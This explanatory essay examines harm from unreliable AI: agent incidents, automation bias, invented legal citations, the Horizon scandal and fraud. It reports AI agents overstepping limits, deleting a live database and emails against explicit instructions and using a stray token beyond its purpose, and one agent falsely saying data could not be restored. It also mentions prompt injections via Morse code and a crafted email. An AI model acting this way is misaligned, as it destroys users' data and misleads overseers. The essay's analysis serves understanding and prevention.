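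The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered databases. If Lemkin had believed the false answer and given up, it could have done more damage than the deletion. He eventually recovered the records and told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

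In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email and permission to delete messages. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent compressed the earlier part of its session to make room, a step known as compaction, and lost her instruction.

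The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Over the next few minutes, she sent it increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database (2026), in the title of *Incident 1542*, says only that it "tried to delete" them. The agent's commands include a note about trashing old mail, so she may have been able to recover the emails from the trash.

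A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which he considered the best model on the market. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It searched for another and found, in an unrelated file, a token, which is a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

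The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume, and the newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

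Crane published his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it restored everything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery in a post dated April 27, three days after the deletion. PocketOS therefore got its three months of bookings back, though it and its customers lost a few days to confusion and manual work.

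This case also shows that a harmful mistake can require skill. A weaker agent might have stopped at the first credential error, or written a command that Railway's software rejected. This agent found a key and used it correctly, but wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

That explanation comes from the agent's own "confession", which Crane quotes at length. The Replit agent also produced one, saying it had panicked. Neither is good evidence of what went on inside the model, because a language model asked to explain itself will write something plausible whether or not it is true. The record of commands and the users' instructions are better evidence, and in all three cases they show an agent doing something its instructions prohibited.

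The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested, but the victims were lucky. Lemkin's data survived because of a feature the agent had told him did not work, and Crane's because of backups he didn't know about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover the files, 23% ended in total loss and another 17% in partial loss. People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

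### What incident counts leave out

Three stories can't show how common such failures are, and the available counts don't help much either. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, TIME, 2026), recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). An OECD monitor that collects news reports automatically counted 435 in January 2026 alone, according to ComplexDiscovery. The monitor found more incidents in a month than the database found in a year, so the totals depend heavily on what each project counts.

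The incident database gained another 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, put 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse in *AI Incident Roundup*. The group includes Yue's inbox and a trading bot that sent away $200,000 in tokens after somebody gave it a prompt in Morse code. The trading bot case was an attack rather than a simple error. Atherton warns that the groups do not measure how often harms occur. Many of the new entries come from Kosovo, partly because he searched for older incidents there that the foreign press had missed. Yue's case happened in February but entered the database in June.

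A count of incidents reflects all four factors in the formula and a fifth, the chance that somebody reports the harm. The 55% rise from 2024 to 2025 could mean that systems became more dangerous, that they became safer while use grew even faster, or that journalists paid more attention. According to the OECD (2025) monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but news coverage is a poor substitute for the number of uses. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database also keeps adding incidents to past years, so the size of a rise may change.

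Counts are an even poorer guide to severity. The same batch has one entry each for software that skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college and for an AI targeting system allegedly involved in a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events disclosed since 2022 and separates those that did real damage from those in which researchers only showed that damage was possible, a distinction the other counts often miss. The Replit deletion is in the first group. A demonstration that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data is in the second, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry's project page belongs to Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a list like this can establish that a type of failure exists and how it happens,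 which is enough for the argument about mediocre AI.

### Whose fault it is

Many people who hear these stories blame the user. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article asked why anybody would let an agent run the delete command. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, another customer said that people would be fine as long as they did not leave a powerful key in a random file. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, criticised both the all-powerful token and Crane's decision to store it where he did.

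This objection is right about the model on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 in a chat window, with no tools and no token, could not have deleted anything. But critics who call AI dangerous usually mean AI as people use it. Danger in that sense, like safety in engineering, is a property of the whole system. The Agent Incident Registry describes agent failures as a model's behaviour combining with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Who is at fault for a harm is also a separate question from how likely it is.

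The objection also leaves out the agent's mistake, which the deletion required as much as it required the broad token. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's software treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated script, and that customers' scripts had relied on this for years. Those scripts run commands that somebody wrote in advance. If a credential fails, an ordinary script stops with an error message instead of searching the disk for another key. The token's broad permissions were tolerable while only predictable programs used them, but became hazardous once an unpredictable program could.

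Several parties can share the fault, depending on what each knew and could have prevented. Yue took more care than most users would. She tested the agent on a small inbox and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. But she also gave it permission to delete real mail when the test inbox had been too small to reveal the problem. The AI Incident Database lists her both as a deployer of the system and as someone it harmed.

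In the PocketOS case, most of the fault seems to lie with Railway. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, Crane got a token with far more power than he needed and no clear warning. Crane was responsible for having no recent backup elsewhere, and Cursor sold a product that broke a rule against destructive actions. Both men had reasons to favor their own side, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's tools for agents.

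Another reason to look first at the companies is that they can prevent the harm more easily than their customers can. Railway closed the gap for all its customers within days by changing its own software. Without that change, each customer would have had to discover separately that a token for managing domains could also erase a database. Replit also announced within days that it would separate test data from live data.

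### Narrower permissions and undo

Lemkin, Yue and Crane all relied on written instructions. A language model treats an instruction as more text to take into account, and it may give it too little weight or, as in Yue's case, lose it. A permission works differently because other software enforces it. If Yue's mail service had allowed the agent to read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would not have mattered. The agent could still have done everything she asked, since she only wanted suggestions.

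Narrow permissions reduce the share of errors that are severe. But they can prevent an agent from doing a job that requires a dangerous power, since an agent that may never delete a file can't clean up a disk. For those jobs, a delay or an undo feature is more useful. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, however the delete command is sent, which gives people time to catch an error that took nine seconds to make. Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a text message to the owner. This helps only if the owner reads the message before approving it, and another reader of the Tom's Hardware article complained that many programmers already set their agents to approve everything automatically.

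A filter that blocks dangerous commands does not prevent every loss of data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) analysed 1,579 test runs in which data was lost. In 63 of them (4%), the agent had not successfully run any command on the researchers' list of destructive ones. Nearly all of those losses followed either an ordinary command that writes data or one that affects a whole server. A filter built from the same list would have allowed those commands, but a backup the agent couldn't reach would still have helped.

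Undo features also have limits. In the 207 file reports, 44% of the harmful operations overwrote something, 39% deleted something and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords. If the 2 severe harms a day in the first example were divided the same way, and users could reverse every overwrite and deletion in time, about 0.34 leaks a day would remain. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo the exposure of a customer's medical history once a stranger has read it. Nor can anyone reverse a death caused by a targeting system. Safeguards have to stop irreversible errors before the system acts.

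## Why people rely on systems that fail

A sceptic about harm from error can argue that people won't rely on a visibly bad tool where mistakes matter, so its errors will mostly affect minor tasks such as writing birthday poems and meeting notes. A hospital that catches a diagnostic program missing tumours will stop using it, and the company that sold it will lose customers. Marcus's argument about mediocre AI assumes that people will go on trusting weak systems with important things, but the sceptic expects that they won't, or not for long.

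### Slow adoption where failure is costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, developed this reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to build products from each new method, test them and rearrange their work around them. This takes longer where errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been too dangerous.

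Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these use simple statistical formulas that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that such fields adopt new methods decades after they are invented, and that safety is a major reason for the delay. They also expect market forces to favour careful companies, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

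Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show why hospitals have reason to be slow to adopt AI, but the example also counts against them. Epic, a medical software company, sold the tool, and one of the inputs during training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that hundreds of hospitals had installed it. Missing a case of sepsis is about as serious as an error can be, but this did not keep the tool out, because the hospitals couldn't see how bad it was.

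The list of 50 uses also consists of systems that an organisation has to choose and install, whereas an employee can simply open a chatbot in a browser. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. In a survey that summer, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they did, up from 80% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that widespread use may still be light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about accidents, because copying a wrong answer into a court filing takes only a minute.

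They want regulators to make companies bear the costs of accidents, and don't claim that the market is enough by itself. Races to cut safety costs have been extremely common across industries, they write, because customers find it hard to judge safety and companies can push the costs of accidents onto other people. They leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't respond to Marcus's example of the army targeting system.

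### When checking falls faster than errors

People check a tool's work partly according to how often they expect to find a mistake. Suppose a tool gets 20% of its answers wrong, and its users, knowing this, check 95% of the answers and catch every error in those they check. Errors then get through only in the unchecked 5%, so 1% of all answers are wrong and uncaught. The next version gets only 2% wrong, and its users, who seldom find an error, check just 10%. A third version gets 0.2% wrong, and nobody checks it.

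| Version | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 95% | 1.0% |
| Second | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Third | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The second version makes a tenth as many errors as the first, yet almost twice as many go uncaught, because the share of answers that users don't check grew eighteenfold, from 5% to 90%. Users would have to check half of its answers to keep uncaught errors at 1.0%. Danger can therefore rise before it falls. By the third version, users who check nothing face less harm per answer than careful users of the first, although wider use could still raise the total harm, as in the earlier model of expected harm.

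The figures are invented, and the rise depends heavily on the assumption that checks always work. If a check caught only 80% of errors, the first version would let through 4.8%, the second 1.84% and the third 0.2%, so each version would be safer than the one before. With these error rates and amounts of checking, the second version is worse than the first only if a check catches more than about 96% of errors. The pattern therefore best fits mistakes that are hard to miss once someone looks, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case. It fits a subtle misdiagnosis less well.

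Even a diligent user may have good reason to stop checking a system that sometimes fails. Suppose a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $100. A sensible user checks every answer until the error rate drops below 1%, then stops. The share of answers with uncaught errors jumps from zero to almost 1%, but he is no worse off, because he saves the cost of checking. Now suppose he bears only $10 of each $100 loss and somebody else bears the rest. He will stop checking once the error rate drops below 10%. At a rate of 5%, an unchecked answer costs him 50 cents on average and costs other people $4.50, though a $1 check would have prevented both losses.

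### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who oversee automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, and then ask the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are badly suited to both tasks. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, and the skills needed to take over fade without practice. She concluded that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely need to intervene.

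Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They distinguished complacency, which is watching a machine less closely than one should, from automation bias, which is accepting its advice without looking for other evidence. Both come from how people divide their attention. People with several things to do take attention away from the task that a machine seems to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the finding that people skip their own checks especially often when they have a lot on their minds. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and practice did not eliminate it.

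In an experiment with mammograms, expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was fictitious, so the experiment measured only how doctors respond to advice they think comes from AI, and staff at a real hospital might notice that a tool is wrong almost a third of the time. Still, these radiologists were well placed to catch the errors, because they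 could see each mammogram and had years of training in how to read it.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Hallucinations are harder to notice than most machines' errors because a chatbot writes them in the same confident prose as its correct answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people trust an answer more when the language is fluent, extensive and apparently human, even if the facts are wrong. Participants in that experiment missed some errors even though they knew what the experiment was about. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that fluent language may worsen automation bias and the habit of treating software as a person.

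Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested how readily people accept a chatbot's mistakes. They used puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the obvious answer is wrong. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) One group worked alone. Another could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, but the researchers had secretly programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

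PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it gave correct answers and about 31% when it gave wrong ones. Participants who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it was wrong. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that the 1,372 participants across all the experiments accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

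These results don't show that people would have been better off without the chatbot. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and people respond to it as they did in the first experiment, they will get 31 + 40*p* percent of the puzzles right on average. This is more than the 46% that people got right alone whenever *p* is above 0.375. A chatbot that was right half the time would raise the average score to 51%, even though people would follow most of its mistakes. But the average is a poor guide if a few wrong answers do far more harm than the right ones do good.

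Another group of researchers tested people with Step 3.5 Flash, which they chose because it was usually wrong on their questions, so deferring to it wasn't sensible. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. The share of people willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. When the researchers offered money for good answers, accuracy with AI rose only to 16%. This matters for the claim that people won't rely on a visibly bad system, because many users evidently couldn't see that this one was bad. Someone who used it for months and suffered for its mistakes might learn not to rely on it, if she found out about them.

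Doctors do somewhat better in some settings, but training in AI doesn't always protect them. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did. Those whose suggestions contained serious planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received clean ones. In a later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in half of the cases. Some of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, which the researchers had derived from three other models. They scored significantly higher than the rest. Designers can therefore reduce overreliance,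 at least when other models can spot the mistake.

The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had made a convincing mistake.

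### Cost pressure and overselling

Checking takes time, which most buyers of AI hope to save. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a mistaken AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve everything a system does, most of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person starts approving things without checking them, or the company loses business to a competitor that reviews less. The two recommend audits, monitoring and automatic stops instead, which need less of a person's time.

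Buyers may also believe that a product needs little checking because the seller has told them so. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or other data-driven software failed and hurt people. In one, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which falsely matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the software to report only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. But its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it didn't know it needed to change the default.

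Some buyers carried on after seeing a system fail. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. An Indiana governor signed a $1.4 billion contract to automate welfare and stuck with the system, which increased denials of applications by 54%. Governments may also want AI for its own sake. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, examined national AI strategies in 2023 and found one that proposed requiring AI in other publicly financed investments.

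In many of these cases, the people who suffered had no say in whether to use the software. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused people of unemployment fraud in more than 20,000 cases, and one man, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy two years before the state cleared him. He had no other unemployment agency to use. Raji and colleagues picked their cases because something had gone wrong, and most of the software was much simpler than a language model, so the cases aren't evidence of how often buyers tolerate bad AI. They do show that a product can stay in use despite failures that would ruin it if the people it harmed were its customers.

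### Invented cases in court

Court decisions suggest that people don't always stop relying on a system when it visibly fails. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

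The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two New York lawyers opposed a motion to dismiss an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

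Anyone can detect an invented case by looking it up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so. *Mata* was also international news. Yet American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Another 885 American entries, well over half the total, involve people who represented themselves. Some of them may have known that the chatbot makes mistakes but preferred it to having no help because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

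After rising, the number of new cases has recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but an error rate can't be calculated from his database or other incident counts, and the recent figures may grow as he finds more decisions. The rise and fall resembles the pattern in the checking example, but growing use could explain the rise even if lawyers checked just as carefully as before.

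Lawyers would still need to check AI's work even if it invented fewer cases. Hicks warns of AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client, which nobody can detect by looking up case names. Lawyers who moved to specialist research tools may also feel safer than they are. These tools retrieve real legal documents before answering, but a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

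Even judges have failed to catch material invented by AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case about teaching in public schools. His law clerk had used generative AI on an order that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The judge's court maintained that the errors were clerical and hadn't affected its legal reasoning.

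### The advice on Meta's internal forum

The Meta incident of March 2026 also began with text that someone failed to check. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague was using an agent to analyse it. The agent posted bad advice without approval. The Information, which broke the story from internal documents, reported that the incident exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees. The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data.

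In statements collected by R2Copilot (2026), Meta stressed that the employee knew he was dealing with a bot, since a footer on the post identified it and his own reply showed that he knew. It added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem with other checks. If so, the employee followed the advice despite knowing that it came from a bot. Meta also pointed out that a human colleague could have given equally bad advice, which is true and counts against blaming everything on AI. But the agent's answer reached the forum without its own user reviewing it first, and a colleague who was unsure might have added that he was guessing.

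### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's worst known case of misplaced trust in software involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu ran it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, liable for it. Over the next sixteen years, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. One of those convicted, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

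In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. But in 2025 the Post Office was still running its branches on a later version of Horizon. As the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues, people find it hard to give up a useful technology once they depend on it.

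English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu held the error records and the Post Office failed to disclose known problems. The Horizon scandal therefore involved concealment as well as overreliance. Judges and juries might have been more sceptical if they had known what the Post Office knew. But the presumption made the concealment far more effective, because it allowed prosecutors to treat a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss of money.

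A system can be right almost all the time and still be poor evidence of guilt. In an invented example, 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 accounts a year, and the software creates a serious false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, but 12 innocent people a year face an accusation. If theft causes another 12 serious shortfalls, half of the people accused are innocent. The Post Office repeatedly told courts that Horizon was robust, but even a true statement about its general accuracy would not have settled whether a particular shortfall was real.

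The Home Office made a similar mistake with software closer to AI. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for visa applicants in 2014, the testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the exam. Raji and colleagues recount that it classed 97% of all the British tests as suspicious and 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. A finding that nearly every test was suspect might have alarmed anyone who considered it, but the Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the results, began cancelling visas en masse. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. At those rates, between about 340 and 10,000 of the invalid results were wrong.

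### Where the objection holds

Some industries do keep unreliable systems away from dangerous work. Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before a new system carries passengers, and investigators publish the causes of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor note that aviation has held AI to its existing safety standards instead of lowering them, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. They also list early twentieth-century aviation among the industries that once raced to the bottom on safety, so customers' fear of crashing was evidently not enough to prevent this.

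Drug approval works in a similar way. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show in controlled studies that a new drug is effective before they may sell it. If a language model proposes a useless molecule, the trial will probably fail and the company will lose money, but most candidates that enter human trials fail anyway. Participants in early trials take some risk, but a model's confident-sounding answer isn't enough to get the drug to millions of patients. When a doctor asks a chatbot for the right dose of a drug already on the market, however, no regulator tests the answer before the patient takes the pill.

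## Harmful uses that tolerate failure

A doctor looking up a dose or a lawyer citing a case needs that particular answer to be right. A fraudster who sends the same false story to 10,000 people needs only a few of them to believe it, and he loses almost nothing when the rest don't. This kind of fraud is an error-tolerant harm, so a system that makes too many errors for honest work can still be useful for committing it.

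### One success or every success

Suppose a system tries a task n times and succeeds with probability p each time. The chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because the only alternative is that all n tries fail. The chance that every try succeeds is pⁿ. More tries raise the first probability and lower the second.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task in about 36% of its runs (0.95²⁰). Over five runs, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, so someone who needs only one success will probably get it. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.6%, so a company that uses it to serve five customers will almost certainly fail at least one of them.

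| Success per step | One 20-step run | At least one of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 5.6% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 48% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.98% | 37% |

As agents improve, they become useful to people who need one success long before they become useful to people who need every run to work. When agents get 90% of steps right, those who need one success already have almost an even chance of getting it, while those who need every run to work still fail more often than not at 99%.

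People who test AI agents measure both how often at least one of several tries succeeds and how often all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the customer-service tasks that the Princeton group later used, recommends the first measure for jobs like programming, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. It proposes the second for customer service, where each customer gets only one of the tries.

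Even recent models can complete far more tasks at least once than they can complete every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of its tries. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times.

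A business can't run a refund 20 times and keep the best result, because any wrong payment will already have gone out. It also may not know which result was best. Many of the failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so its messages showed no sign of the failure. Retries are also impractical in industrial maintenance, according to *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents in that field.

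Both legitimate and harmful work vary in how much failure they can tolerate. A chemist looking for a new drug can discard a thousand useless molecules, but a saboteur with only one chance has to succeed the first time. Criminals do have an advantage, because other people often bear the consequences of their failures. A company that sends a customer an incorrect bill has to apologise and correct it, while a fraudster moves on to the next target.

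### When another try doesn't help

The 89% figure assumes that the tries are independent, that failures waste little time or money, that nobody notices them, and that the user can recognise a success.

Independence often fails because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. If Qwen3.8-27B had an independent 52% chance of success on every try at every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries at only about two tasks in a million, and would almost never fail all 20. It actually succeeded on every try at 11% of tasks and on at least one try at 89%, so some tasks are easy for it and others are close to impossible. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts an older result with the same pattern. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at retail tasks and on all eight tries at 25% of them, while independence would predict 2%.

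Putting an average success rate into the formulas therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at 36% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, so five tries achieve no more than one. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of the 18 tasks in one category. A criminal using the model for that kind of task would gain little from trying again.

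*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a short run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. Three failures in a row on a single task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. Someone who tests a dangerous request three times and gets nothing useful has therefore learned very little about what a user who keeps trying could get.

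The cost of each attempt matters as much. In a hypothetical example, a message costs a fraudster a tenth of a cent, and one recipient in 100,000 sends him $500. He therefore spends $100 for every $500 he takes. If each message cost a full cent, he would spend $1,000 to take the same $500, so he could no longer tolerate that failure rate.

Detection reduces the chance of eventual success most for the least reliable systems. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and each failed run has a chance d of getting the user caught or locked out for good. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or is stopped, his chance of success is p / (p + (1 − p)d). If d is 10%, someone whose system succeeds in 36% of runs has an 85% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 9% for someone whose system succeeds in 1% of runs. Without detection, both would eventually succeed. So an unreliable tool gives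 defenders some protection, but only if they notice the failures and act on them.

### Fraud and propaganda

Fraud and propaganda meet these conditions better than most crimes. Each attempt takes little effort, many failed messages are simply ignored, and the fraudster knows he has succeeded when the money arrives. Both require many plausible messages, which a language model can produce whether or not it gets its facts right. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, published soon after ChatGPT's release, Marcus based his warning about misinformation on how well such systems imitate human styles. A few months later, he quoted Europol, the European Union's police agency, which expected language models to help criminals commit online fraud faster, more convincingly and on a much larger scale. Europol also expected criminals to win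 victims' trust by imitating the way particular people speak.

Hallucination is a defect in a legal brief because the reader relies on the brief being true. The main claim in a fraudulent letter is already false, and one more invented detail doesn't hurt the sender unless the victim can check it. Some errors would still hurt the sender, since a victim will probably throw away a letter that names the wrong bank. But the letter only needs to fit what the victim already believes, which is a much lower standard than accuracy.

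Experiments on political persuasion suggest that readers are poor at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a collaboration between the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford researchers. Participants held text conversations with a person or an AI model that was trying to change their minds, and the researchers checked the claims it made. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated as true ones with a change of opinion and with a feeling of having learned a lot.

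A propagandist has to get people to read his text as well as produce it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in audience size than in persuasiveness. Platforms that verify accounts make an audience harder to reach. If nobody opens a million false articles, all of them count as failures in the formula.

### Does weak grounding make a model easier to misuse?

Marcus thinks that propaganda works despite errors, and also that the errors and the misuse have a common cause. Both come from a model's poor grounding in fact, which makes it easier to steer into falsehood. In his reply to Newton, he described such a system as "blind to facts". The idea is that a language model continues text plausibly but has no dependable record of the world, so little stops it from writing a false story when asked.

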